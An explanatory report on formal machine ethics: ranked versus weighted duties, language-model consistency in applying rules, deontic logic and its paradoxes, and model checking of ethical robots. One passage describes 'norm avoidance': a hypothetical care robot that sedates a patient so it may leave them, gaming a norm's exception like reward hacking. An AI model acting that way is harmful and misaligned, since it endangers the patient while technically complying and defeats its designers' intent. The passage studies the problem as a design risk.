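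By this definition, a fixed weighted sum is a rule, because its designer settles every trade-off before the robot works with any patient. Ross's considered opinion is a standard. Kaplow's argument therefore gives designers a reason to prefer a fixed formula to case-by-case judgement, but no reason to prefer a ranking to fixed weights.

In his 1991 account of rules, Frederick Schauer stresses their drawback. A rule is a generalization that people follow even where following it doesn't serve its purpose. For example, a restaurant's ban on dogs keeps out even a perfectly behaved dog. But if the staff made an exception whenever the ban's purpose called for one, customers could no longer rely on the ban. How predictable a rule makes decisions therefore depends on whether the people who apply it stick to it.

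Judges don't always follow the law. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case in which the states involved had different laws. Some judges had to apply a rule that selects the law of the state where the accident happened, and others had to apply a standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. About 77% followed the law under the rule, and fewer than half did under the standard.

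The evidence favoring rules is weaker than the percentages suggest. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published abstract they claim "at best weak evidence". The percentages also measure obedience rather than foreseeability. Some judges who should have applied the standard used the traditional rule instead, and a judge who always did that would be easy to predict but often wrong. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on the blog Conflict of Laws, Klerman and Spamann say the decisions were less predictable than they had expected, even under seemingly clear rules.

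In an earlier experiment, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave judges an appeal and varied whether a weak precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The professors predicted badly despite knowing the law well, because the judges weren't deciding by it.

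Language models stick to rules more closely. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated that experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports another test, in which AI models decided which state's law applies and applied the rules consistently and without a mistake.

A much larger study, Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared three models from 2024 and 2025 with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Humans balanced the two, and their decisions varied far more than the models' did.

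So a model can be consistent without a rule. Sentencing is another example, since it usually leaves the judge a good deal of discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional criminal cases with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences differed from each other much less than the judges' did. Standards are unpredictable in court partly because different judges apply them. A thousand care robots running the same program don't have this problem, whether the program settles conflicts by ranking rules or by weighing duties.

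### Can people forecast a machine?

The best recent evidence about ordinary people comes from a study of social media feeds. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms that rank political posts. Participants looked at a feed the algorithm had ranked, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would place higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

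The researchers expected people to do well only if an algorithm met three conditions. It had to use a concept that comes readily to mind, the concept had to form a single coherent idea, and people had to apply it the same way the algorithm did. Accuracy averaged 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the other 20. The lowest accuracy among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the other 20 was 61.6%.

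The algorithm's inner workings mattered much less. People could forecast one that used a large language model to rate the quality of the writing, but not one that counted commas. They did little better than chance on two others, one that used weights and one that used a conditional rule. The first subtracted twenty times the retweets from the likes and divided by the views. The second put well-written posts first if they had more than the median number of likes, and badly written posts first if they didn't.

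None of the 25 was a ranking of several rules. The results suggest, though, that how easily people can predict a ranking's verdicts depends on how often the top rule decides. If it nearly always does, the machine appears to follow one idea, such as "it calls the nurse whenever somebody might come to harm", and people should find it easy to predict. If options usually tie on the top rule, so that the fifth or sixth rule decides, a ranking may be as hard to predict as the mixtures were. The smart home would have failed the third condition, because its developers and its program applied the idea of a "means" differently.

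The participants had to discover the algorithm's rule for themselves, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether publishing the rules helps. Those who described the algorithm's aim exactly right were correct 97.5% of the time, which suggests that people can apply a rule once they have it. But nearly all who got the aim right or almost right had been assigned one of the five easy algorithms. Popowski and colleagues also point to earlier work in which showing people how a model worked could make them worse at predicting it, because the true account was more complicated than their own.

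People can also predict an AI's decisions without knowing its rule. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), about half of the participants who correctly predicted at least 80% of an AI's decisions could name the pattern it used. The rest described something else or nothing. A nurse who has worked beside the care robot for a year may therefore predict its actions better than a visitor who has read its rules, even if the nurse can't explain how.

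Machines can also learn to forecast other machines. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes models trained to predict, from one example of a language model's written reasoning, whether that model would give the same answer if run again and how it would respond if the question changed. The trained forecasters did better than strong readers that saw the same reasoning but had no such training.

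### Do language models apply written rules consistently?

Anyone who predicts a verdict from a rule assumes that the rule means the same thing wherever it appears. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this assumption on six language models. They reduced OpenAI's published specification for its models to 57 short rules, such as "Be warm" and "Comply with applicable laws". Each model then judged whether an AI's replies in 500 conversations broke the rules, first checking one rule at a time and then all 57 at once.

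Breaking one rule means breaking the set, so the two methods should agree. With two rules, they disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the model. With all 57 rules, they disagreed in 40% to 80%.

Some of this increase comes from the number of judgements. If a model wrongly found a violation in 1% of its separate judgements, and the errors were independent, 57 judgements would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. But the verdicts on individual rules also changed, with 65% to 79% of the rules showing a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency when the other rules were present. In one conversation, an AI told a parent what doses of melatonin to use for a 10-year-old and said it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice,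 but not when it saw all 57 rules.

OpenAI's specification sorts its rules into five levels of authority. Liao and colleagues repeated the test with these levels included to see whether ranking the rules helps. Disagreement fell for three models, rose for two, and didn't change significantly for the sixth. Even when the researchers counted missed violations only for the highest-level rules, every model was inconsistent in at least 20% of conversations.

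A more detailed ranking may do better. The researchers had a program rewrite the 57 rules to make them less ambiguous, and the two best versions added an explicit hierarchy and exemptions for certain rules. With these versions, one of the six models became consistent in 18% and 21% of a fresh set of conversations where it had been inconsistent before, and became inconsistent in only 4%. The rewriting changed more than the ranking, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the ranking.

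Designers can also tell every model how to read the rules, for example by keeping to the literal wording. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this should reduce disagreement between models on average, but in its experiments some of these instructions didn't do so consistently.

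## Deontic logic: proving what a robot may do

Deontic logic is the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Each symbol has one fixed meaning, so anyone who checks a proof step by step gets the same result, whereas a language model may interpret a rule strictly in one conversation and leniently in the next. If a designer can write a robot's duties in a deontic logic, a program called a theorem prover can work out what they imply for an act before the robot performs it. But in the best-known deontic logic, conflicting duties produce a contradiction, and a common repair is to give some duties priority over others.

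### Operators and axioms

Let n stand for "The robot notifies a nurse" and ¬n for its negation. O(n) means that n is obligatory. The other two notions follow from this one:

- Notifying is forbidden, F(n), if not notifying is obligatory: O(¬n).
- Notifying is permitted, P(n), if it isn't forbidden: ¬O(¬n).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces these definitions to William of Ockham in the Middle Ages. It names G. H. von Wright, who published his system in 1951, as the central early figure in modern symbolic deontic logic.

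Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds three principles to ordinary logic. The letters p and q stand for any statements, and the arrow means "if … then".

- O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- If logic alone proves p, then O(p). This makes it obligatory that the robot either notifies a nurse or doesn't, which is odd but harmless. Logicians keep the rule mostly for convenience.

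Two useful patterns of reasoning follow, and *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) illustrates both. An obligation extends to whatever it logically implies, so if drivers ought to go no faster than 50 miles per hour, they ought to go no faster than 100. Obligations also combine. Suppose the law requires Smith to join the military or do alternative service, and her religion forbids her to join the military. Then she ought to do alternative service, though neither duty alone implies it.

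SDL can also be understood intuitively as dividing all the ways the world could go into those that are morally acceptable and those that are not. An act is obligatory if the robot performs it in every acceptable world. The ban on conflicts amounts to assuming that at least one world is acceptable.

### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Suppose the care robot's designer writes two duties as requirements. To prevent harm, the robot must notify a nurse when a patient misses a vital dose. To respect autonomy, it must not notify anyone against the patient's wishes. A patient then refuses a vital tablet.

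1. O(n), from the duty to prevent harm.
2. O(¬n), from the duty to respect autonomy.
3. O(n) → ¬O(¬n), from the ban on conflicts.
4. ¬O(¬n), from lines 1 and 3.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. A theorem prover given these duties could therefore prove that the robot is permitted to switch off a ventilator.

Dropping the ban on conflicts removes the contradiction but doesn't help much. Let q be any statement, such as "The robot locks the fire exit".

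1. n → (¬n → q) is a truth of ordinary logic, since n and ¬n can't both hold.
2. Logic alone proves it, so O(n → (¬n → q)).
3. Since O(n), the first principle gives O(¬n → q).
4. Since O(¬n), the same principle gives O(q).

It follows that the robot ought to lock the fire exit. Since q could equally be "The robot doesn't lock the fire exit", everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion. In terms of acceptable worlds, the robot can't both notify and not notify, so no world is acceptable. Any claim about "every acceptable world" is then trivially true.

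A more cautious logic might combine two obligations only when they are consistent. Nair and Horty show that this isn't enough. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. The first obligation implies that you ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal. This new obligation is consistent with the obligation not to meet him, so the logic combines them and concludes that you ought to throw Sam into the canal.

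One defence of the ban on conflicts is that O stands for what Ross called a person's actual duty, and actual duties never conflict. But then the logic can only be used to state the resulting duty after somebody has resolved the conflict by other means. A designer who wants to resolve conflicts within the logic needs a way to represent prima facie duties.

### A duty that arises when the robot has failed

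SDL also has trouble with duties that apply only because someone has broken another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard puzzle in 1963. Here is a version for a robot that has to deliver a tablet by eight o'clock, with d for "The robot delivers the tablet on time" and r for "The robot reports a missed dose":

1. The robot ought to deliver the tablet on time: O(d).
2. It ought to be that if the robot delivers on time, it doesn't report a missed dose: O(d → ¬r).
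3. If the robot doesn't deliver on time, it ought to report a missed dose: ¬d → O(r).
4. The robot doesn't deliver on time: ¬d.

Most nursing homes probably have such mornings. But lines 1 and 2 imply O(¬r), while lines 3 and 4 imply O(r), so the situation is contradictory in SDL.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes several possible solutions. A designer could rewrite line 2 as d → O(¬r), which removes the clash. But in ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the new line 2 follows from line 4 and adds nothing. Worse, O(d) and O(r) still combine, so the robot ought to deliver the tablet on time and also report that it didn't.

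The logicians Carmo and Jones distinguish ideal from actual obligations. The robot's ideal obligation is to deliver and not report, but given that it has failed to deliver, its actual obligation is to report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind should guide action. If both should, the robot can't comply. The encyclopedia suggests that the two obligations are of the same kind but apply at different times. Before eight the robot ought to deliver, and after eight it ought to report.

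Deontic temporal logic adds operators for time, such as G for "always", so a designer can write that at all times, if the robot has missed a delivery, it ought to report it. According to *Formal Raising*, Priya and Rao recently proposed such a logic for specifying and verifying the fairness and explainability of AI systems. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses one for research that looks for signs of mental health in people's financial data. It turns requirements from an ethics review, a data-protection assessment and the EU's AI Act into obligations and prohibitions over time, then compiles these into constraints for verification.

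Timing doesn't solve every version of the puzzle. Suppose a corridor ought to be clear, and if it isn't, it ought to have a warning light. When the corridor is blocked, it still ought to be clear, and at that same moment it ought to have the light.

### Solving a conflict with ranked defaults

The philosopher John Horty replaces fixed obligations with default rules, adapting a logic that Raymond Reiter devised for computer science in 1980. A default makes one fact a reason for a conclusion, and the conclusion stands unless something defeats that reason. Take two defaults for the care robot:

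- A: If the patient refuses the tablet, don't notify a nurse.
- B: If the missed dose is vital, notify a nurse.

Suppose the designer ranks B above A. When the dose is minor, only A applies, so the robot ought not to notify anyone.

When the dose is vital, both defaults apply. To resolve the conflict, the program looks for a stable set of defaults by testing every default against a candidate set. A default passes if its condition holds, the set's conclusions don't contradict its own, and no higher-ranked default that applies supports the opposite conclusion. The set is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that pass.

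| Candidate set | Defaults that pass | Stable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | B, because A loses to the higher-ranked B | No |
| A only | None: A loses to B, and A's conclusion contradicts B | No |
| B only | B | Yes |
| A and B | None, because they contradict each other | No |

The only stable set is B alone, so the robot ought to notify a nurse. The program never concludes that the robot ought not to notify, so there is no pair of conflicting obligations to cause an explosion.

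Without a ranking, A alone and B alone would both be stable, and the logic would provide no basis for choosing between them. Nair and Horty think some reasons really are unranked. Two reasons may be equally strong, as when someone has promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same evening. Others may be too different to compare, and here Nair and Horty cite Sartre's wartime student, who felt bound both to fight for his country and to stay with his mother.

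Some repairs don't use priorities. *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, by Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, limits when two obligations may combine. This can keep a conflict from making everything obligatory, but a robot that ought to notify and ought not to notify still needs a way to choose.

### Does the logic need a fixed ranking?

Nair and Horty name several sources for the priorities in a default logic besides a list written in advance. A rule about penguins takes precedence over a rule about birds because it is more specific. A colonel's order overrides a major's because of rank, and a recent court decision carries more authority than an older one.

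Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, build two such sources into a defeasible logic, which withdraws conclusions when exceptions turn up. Their program follows a person's changing instructions about privacy and treats sharing as forbidden unless that person has permitted it. Suppose Karli says that it must share her health conditions with her children, and later says not to share her medical records. The later, broader ban cancels the earlier instruction, so the program can't tell the children anything. But if she forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions and also allows it to share her medical records, the narrower ban survives, whichever she said first. The program works out which instruction prevails from their scope and timing, without a ranked list, and in doubtful cases it tends not to share.

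Horty also lets priorities be the conclusions of other defaults. The care robot's designer could add a third rule that A outranks B if the patient understands what refusing the vital dose will do. For such a patient, this reverses the order of the two defaults, and the robot doesn't notify a nurse. Someone could respond with another default, such as that severe pain casts doubt on a patient's understanding, which the program would also take into account. This is much closer to Ross's judgement of each case than to Asimov's Laws, except that every step of the argument is written down.

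A reason can also fail without being outweighed by a stronger one. If a technician finds that the robot misheard the patient, who had not refused, A no longer counts. Nair and Horty call this undercutting, and argue that picturing reasons as weights on a scale doesn't capture it.

Priorities have trouble with reasons that add up. In one of Nair and Horty's examples, seeing one aunt is not reason enough for Max to attend an inconvenient wedding, but seeing two is. The care robot can face the same problem. If autonomy has a weight of 1.5 and the other two duties a weight of 1, then when the dose is vital, notifying a nurse instead of accepting the refusal gains 4 points on preventing harm and 4 on doing good but loses 6 on autonomy. Neither gain outweighs the loss alone, but together they do. If the designer instead writes three defaults and ranks autonomy above each of the others, autonomy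 defeats them one at a time and the robot accepts the refusal.

The designer can fix this by adding a fourth default for harm and lost benefit together, but will need another for every combination that matters. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how the priority of a combined reason depends on its parts. Simply adding the parts can give the wrong answer, because two symptoms may each be a reason to give a drug, yet together indicate a third disease for which the drug is wrong.

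Other logics use weights directly. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives each norm a weight, and the machine picks the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. The logic avoids explosion by applying obligations only to single statements, never to "either this or that", so the step that put Sam in the canal cannot be written in it.

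The main example is a car with an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. If the car knows that a cyclist is there, moving right violates the norm with weight 2 and staying violates the norm with weight 1, so it stays. If it knows that no cyclist is there, moving right violates neither norm, so it moves. If it doesn't know, it assumes the worst case for each option and stays, even when the lane is empty.

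They then rewrite the norms to refer to what the car believes. The car must move right if it can rule out a cyclist and must not move right otherwise. The two norms now never apply at the same time, so the designer doesn't have to weigh or rank them. But the logic represents beliefs and not probabilities, so the designer still has to decide how small the chance of a cyclist must be for the car to rule one out.

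Weights also handle the case of the missed tablet. Once the robot has failed to deliver it, reporting the failure leaves one violation, while not reporting it leaves two. Reporting therefore gives the lower total weight of violations, whatever the individual weights, provided no other norm interferes. A strict ranking also favours reporting, because both options break the duty to deliver but only staying silent breaks the duty to report.

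### Acting only on a proof

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should perform only acts that a prover can show are permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen. The robot should also perform every relevant act that its ethical code makes obligatory, subject to ties and conflicts.

Engineers first translate an ethical code from plain English into a formal logic. They then add general truths about such things as time and events, and particular facts such as the hospital's floor plan. The prover reasons from all of this. If it can't reach a verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while human overseers work on the question with interactive proof software. Because the humans need to follow the reasoning, Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proofs that proceed the way mathematicians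 argue, rather than the more efficient style that many provers use but almost nobody can read.

They demonstrate the method on an intensive care unit with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug, and could delay the drug to save money. The outcome is best if neither robot does so and worst if both do.

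The logic is a version of one by Horty, with separate operators for "this robot sees to it that" and "this robot ought to see to it that". SDL lacks these, since it says only that something ought to be the case and not who must bring it about. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote four candidate codes and asked, for each one, whether the best outcome follows:

| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
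| --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh | The first robot ends life support | No |
| Harsh, extended | The same, and the second robot delays the drug | No |
| Humane | The second robot doesn't delay the drug | No |
| Humane, extended | The same, and the first robot doesn't end life support | Yes |

The "no" for the humane code is the most instructive. That code requires no wrong action, but it leaves out life support, so it is consistent with a situation in which the second patient gets the drug and the first patient dies. A designer who had tested only the second robot could easily miss this gap.

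Still, the proof established rather little. The extended humane code forbids both misdeeds, and the proof assumes that the robots fulfil their stringent obligations, so unsurprisingly neither misdeed occurs. Humans had already judged which outcome was best. None of the four codes contains a conflict between duties, so the example doesn't test how the method would settle one. If a code written in SDL did contain a conflict, the safeguard would fail completely, because the prover could prove any act permissible.

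### Objections and replies

Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of code to humans and express no preference between ethical theories. A hospital could mix theories, taking a utilitarian approach to painkiller doses and a stricter one to mercy killing. They say engineers should not deploy robots in life-or-death situations if nobody can state a suitable code in clear language. This position is consistent, but it leaves validation entirely to the people who write the code.

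Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, doubts that people can list their moral principles in advance. For example, a robot with the axiom "Do not harm" would condemn a surgeon for cutting into a willing patient. Olson instead proposes a procedure based on Kant, much like Hooker and Kim's test of reasons. The machine forbids an act if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose did the same. It forbids a false promise to repay a loan, since nobody would believe such promises in that world. The logic handles three cases from Kantian ethics without built-in moral rules, but somebody still has to supply the background facts, including what people would believe in the hypothetical world.

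A prover also works only on symbols, so something has to translate the ward into formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch Asimov's First Law as a formula stating, roughly, that if a state of affairs would injure a human, a robot ought to see to it that the state doesn't come about. The logical structure fits on one line, but the formula doesn't specify how to recognize an injury. If the robot's sensors register a sleeping patient as one who has refused a tablet, the prover will derive the wrong duty even though its proof is valid.

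Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, accept that a machine must turn what it perceives into formulas, and that reports from several machines will almost certainly conflict. They add an adjudicator that compares the arguments for and against each claim, taking their strength into account. The reply is reasonable, but it reintroduces weighing to settle the facts instead of the duties.

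Even with perfect symbols, the search for a proof may never end. Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic (ordinary logic with "all" and "some"), whether it is provable. There is therefore no general way to tell whether an unfinished search will succeed. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues replied that a robot's knowledge of its field would contain no more than about four million formulas, that provers could already handle sets of that size fast enough, and that they were getting faster. A designer can also choose a simpler logic. The logic in the hospital example and the basic logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni are both decidable, which means that some procedure always gives an answer eventually.

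Even a valid proof may take too long to find. Treating an unproved act as forbidden is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If the care robot has to prove that it may notify a nurse about a vital dose, a proof that comes too late has the same effect on the patient as a wrong verdict.

The robot still has to wait for its overseers when it faces a true dilemma, such as two residents falling at once when the code favours neither. Bringsjord and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that logic-based machines can't resolve dilemmas unless they can adjudicate between incompatible arguments. They present their adjudicator as a step towards that ability and don't claim to have solved dilemmas.

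In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledged that their two conditions describe robots that never do wrong. Robots will work with people who sometimes do, so the robots need to handle duties like those in Chisholm's puzzle. The researchers pointed to deontic logics that can do this and said they were working to automate them.

### Robots that learn under a norm

A reinforcement learner uses trial and error to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible, rather than searching for a proof before each act. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) add a deontic constraint to this process. In their example, a home-care robot reminds a person to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast, and it earns more reward for finishing quickly. The norms are that breakfast usually follows the shower, that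 medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person may linger over coffee. Writing all this into one reward is error-prone, so Makarova and Abbas keep the norms separate and look for the most rewarding policy among those that satisfy them.

This amounts to a ranking in which the constraints set a minimum that the policy must meet. The constraints can include probabilities, such as an obligation to have at least a 0.5 probability of reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such figures from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable. But the logic defines an obligation as what holds when the agent acts to maximize expected value, so weighing is part of the meaning of "ought". Makarova and Abbas prove that their algorithm reaches a locally optimal policy, although a very different policy might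 be better. They don't yet deal with conflicts between norms.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a supervisor decides which norms apply. Advisers representing different stakeholders argue for and against applying a norm in the current situation, and the learner adjusts to the result. Each exception comes with a reason that a person can read, as in Horty's logic.

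A learner can also exploit a norm's exceptions. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to learners gaming their rewards. Suppose a robot must not leave a patient alone unless the patient is asleep, and it gets more reward by finishing its other tasks. It might learn to sedate the patient so that it can leave. At every moment, a prover would correctly show that the robot had complied with the norm. The designer would have to anticipate this and add a rule against bringing about the exception. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce the problem but leaves formal guarantees for the whole system to future work.

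## Checking ranked and weighing robots exhaustively

A model checker tests a robot's decision program by brute force, whereas a theorem prover has to find a chain of reasoning from the robot's rules to a verdict. The checker runs the program until the program needs a piece of information, supplies one possible answer, and lets the program continue. When the program finishes or reaches a state that has come up before, the checker goes back and supplies a different answer. It repeats this until it has tried every combination of answers, testing throughout whether a stated property holds. If the property fails, the checker outputs the inputs that made it fail.

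The care robot is small enough to check in this way. Each of its nine scores can take five values, so there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 possible tables. Suppose the designer wants to show that the robot never picks an option when another would prevent more harm. A robot with a strict ranking that puts preventing harm first passes on every table. A robot with equal weights fails. In the table for the minor dose, for example, it reminds the patient even though notifying a nurse scores better on preventing harm. Both robots pass the test of never picking an option that another beats on all three duties.

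A counterexample doesn't necessarily show a fault in the robot. Many people would prefer the reminder about the minor dose, so they would keep the robot as it is and drop the property.

Most robots measure distances and times, which can take any value, so nobody can list all their inputs. Engineers therefore separate the part that makes decisions from the parts that sense and move. They then reduce the decision-making part's inputs to a few cases, such as which of two options keeps a person further from danger.

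### One robot built both ways

In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tested an ethical controller on e-pucks, small, simple robots. The robot running the controller had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks stood in for humans heading for the hole, and the robot could move into their path so that their collision avoidance would turn them away.

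The controller gave each possible move a weighted sum of four scores: how close the move brought the robot to its goal, whether it put the robot in danger, whether it left a human in danger, and how close it took the robot to the humans. The robot made the move with the highest total. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the robot succeeded every time with one human. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended on noise, on which human moved first, and on whether the robot had time to reach both.

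Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the controller as a ranking, with humans above robots. The new version chooses an action by elimination:

1. It simulates every available action and gives each predicted outcome a severity. The 2014 design suggested 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.
2. It keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for humans.
3. Of those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for the robot.
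4. Of those, it takes the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

The two controllers differ less than this suggests. Dennis and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can behave like their ranking if the weights are suitable, and that the 2014 robot's weights were. So the first robot already put humans first, and the rebuilding mainly changed how the program encoded this priority.

The ranked version still does some weighing, because it adds up the severities for all the humans. With the values suggested in 2014, three people who each suffer a collision count for 12, and one person who falls into the hole counts for 10. If those were the only two options, the robot would let the person fall.

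Dennis and colleagues checked the ranked controller in two ways. One check covered only the decision component. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any subset of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 subsets for each action and 65,536 combinations across the four actions. The checker confirmed that the component picks an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action would do the same. It also confirmed that the component sacrifices the robot only if each alternative would either put the robot in the hole too or harm a human. The problem with three collisions couldn't show up, because the test allowed each action at most one human collision.

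The other check used a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that a human doesn't fall if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a clear path to them.

The first model checker couldn't prove that nobody falls, because one of the humans can. A second model checker, which calculates probabilities, found that one human never falls and the other falls 71.9% of the time. At the start, neither human seems to be in danger, so the robot heads for its goal and stops in a far corner. From there, the hole often lies between the robot and the second human. The robot always picks the action with the least bad predicted outcome, as was proved, but it looks only one action ahead,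 and its harmless first move makes the later rescue impossible.

In the grid world, the robot always saved at least one human and saved both 28% of the time, which is better than the original e-puck did. The ranking doesn't explain the improvement, which Dennis and colleagues attribute mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can get anywhere in a single step.

### An aircraft has to land

Louise Dennis and others applied the same method in 2016 to an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. As Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe it, the aircraft's ranking treats harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. It has up to four landing sites:

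| Landing site | What landing there would violate |
| --- | --- |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Empty field | Nothing |

The checker tried every combination of available sites. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it has no empty field to land in. Four sites make only 15 combinations with at least one site, so a person could have checked them by hand. Checking by hand also shows that the ranking doesn't settle the choice between the road and the field with power lines. Landing on either violates the same principle, although landing in that field might also damage other aircraft on the ground.

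Dennis and Fisher distinguish two uses of model checking. The first, verification, tests whether a program follows its ranking. The second, which is closer to validation, tests whether the ranking gives the verdicts people want in particular scenarios, such as the landing sites. They tried the second kind of test on the smart home that would not evacuate, checking whether the house always evacuates in a fire, day or night. Its developers had not foreseen the problem from reading the rules, but an exhaustive check has to include a fire at night.

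In the aircraft, a separate planning system labels each plan with the principles it would violate. The proof takes these labels as given, so if the planner overlooks the people in a field, the aircraft may land on them without breaking its ranking. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that the designers of most of the ethical machines they surveyed had concentrated on the reasoning and supplied the facts by very simple means.

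### Asimov's Laws in a walking robot

In 2019, researchers from Bristol and Liverpool demonstrated what they believed was the first formally verified ethical robot. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes two humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One robot followed Asimov's Laws, and the other played the part of a human. Two objects, one safe and one "dangerous", were on the far side of the arena. The researchers chose the Laws because they are simple and well known, and don't recommend them as a code of ethics.

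About once a second, the robot simulates its options. It assumes that the human doesn't know which object is dangerous and is walking straight towards the nearest object in their path. If every option would leave the human too close to the danger, a planner adds three points on the human's path where the robot could step in. The robot then compares all the options on the First, Second and Third Laws in turn. Each Law has a threshold that works like the care robot's floor. For example, any option that keeps the human at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object is good enough on the First Law.

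In the trials, the Laws overrode one another as intended. When the robot's own goal was the dangerous object, it went to the safe one instead, but it went to the dangerous object when the human ordered it to. When the human also started walking towards the danger, the robot broke off to block the human's path and carried out the order once the human had stopped.

An earlier version of the robot had combined its measurements into a single number. Bremner and colleagues gave this up because people found it harder to understand and because arbitrary numbers produce an enormous or infinite set of cases. The ranked version lets the checker ignore the actual distances. For each Law and each pair of options, it needs to consider only three possibilities: the first option is better, the second is better, or neither is. The checker then tested three properties, which in words are:

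- First Law: the chosen option doesn't put the human in significant danger, unless the alternative would put them in greater danger.
- Second Law: if the chosen option leaves the robot further from where the human ordered it to go, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
- Third Law: if the chosen option is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative would either leave it much further from where the human ordered it to go or bring the human closer to danger.

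All three properties held, but the cost rose steeply with the number of options:

| | Two options | Three options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |
| Time for the First Law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Time for the Second Law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Time for the Third Law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |

Checking takes more computation as options are added because the checker works with pairs of options. Two options form one pair, and three form three. Each pair has three possible results on each of the three Laws and two on each of two tie-breakers, which concern how far the robot must walk and how long it can wait for the human. The robot may also believe or not believe that danger is close. That makes at most 216 combinations of inputs for two options and up to about 2.5 million for three.

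The times for three options also depend on extra assumptions. Bremner and colleagues stopped their first attempt after a week. They had put no limits on the inputs, so the checker tried impossible ones, in which the first option beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. With no best option, the program picks nothing, and the checker quickly found a counterexample to the property that the robot eventually chooses something. They then assumed that the comparisons never form such cycles, and all the proofs succeeded.

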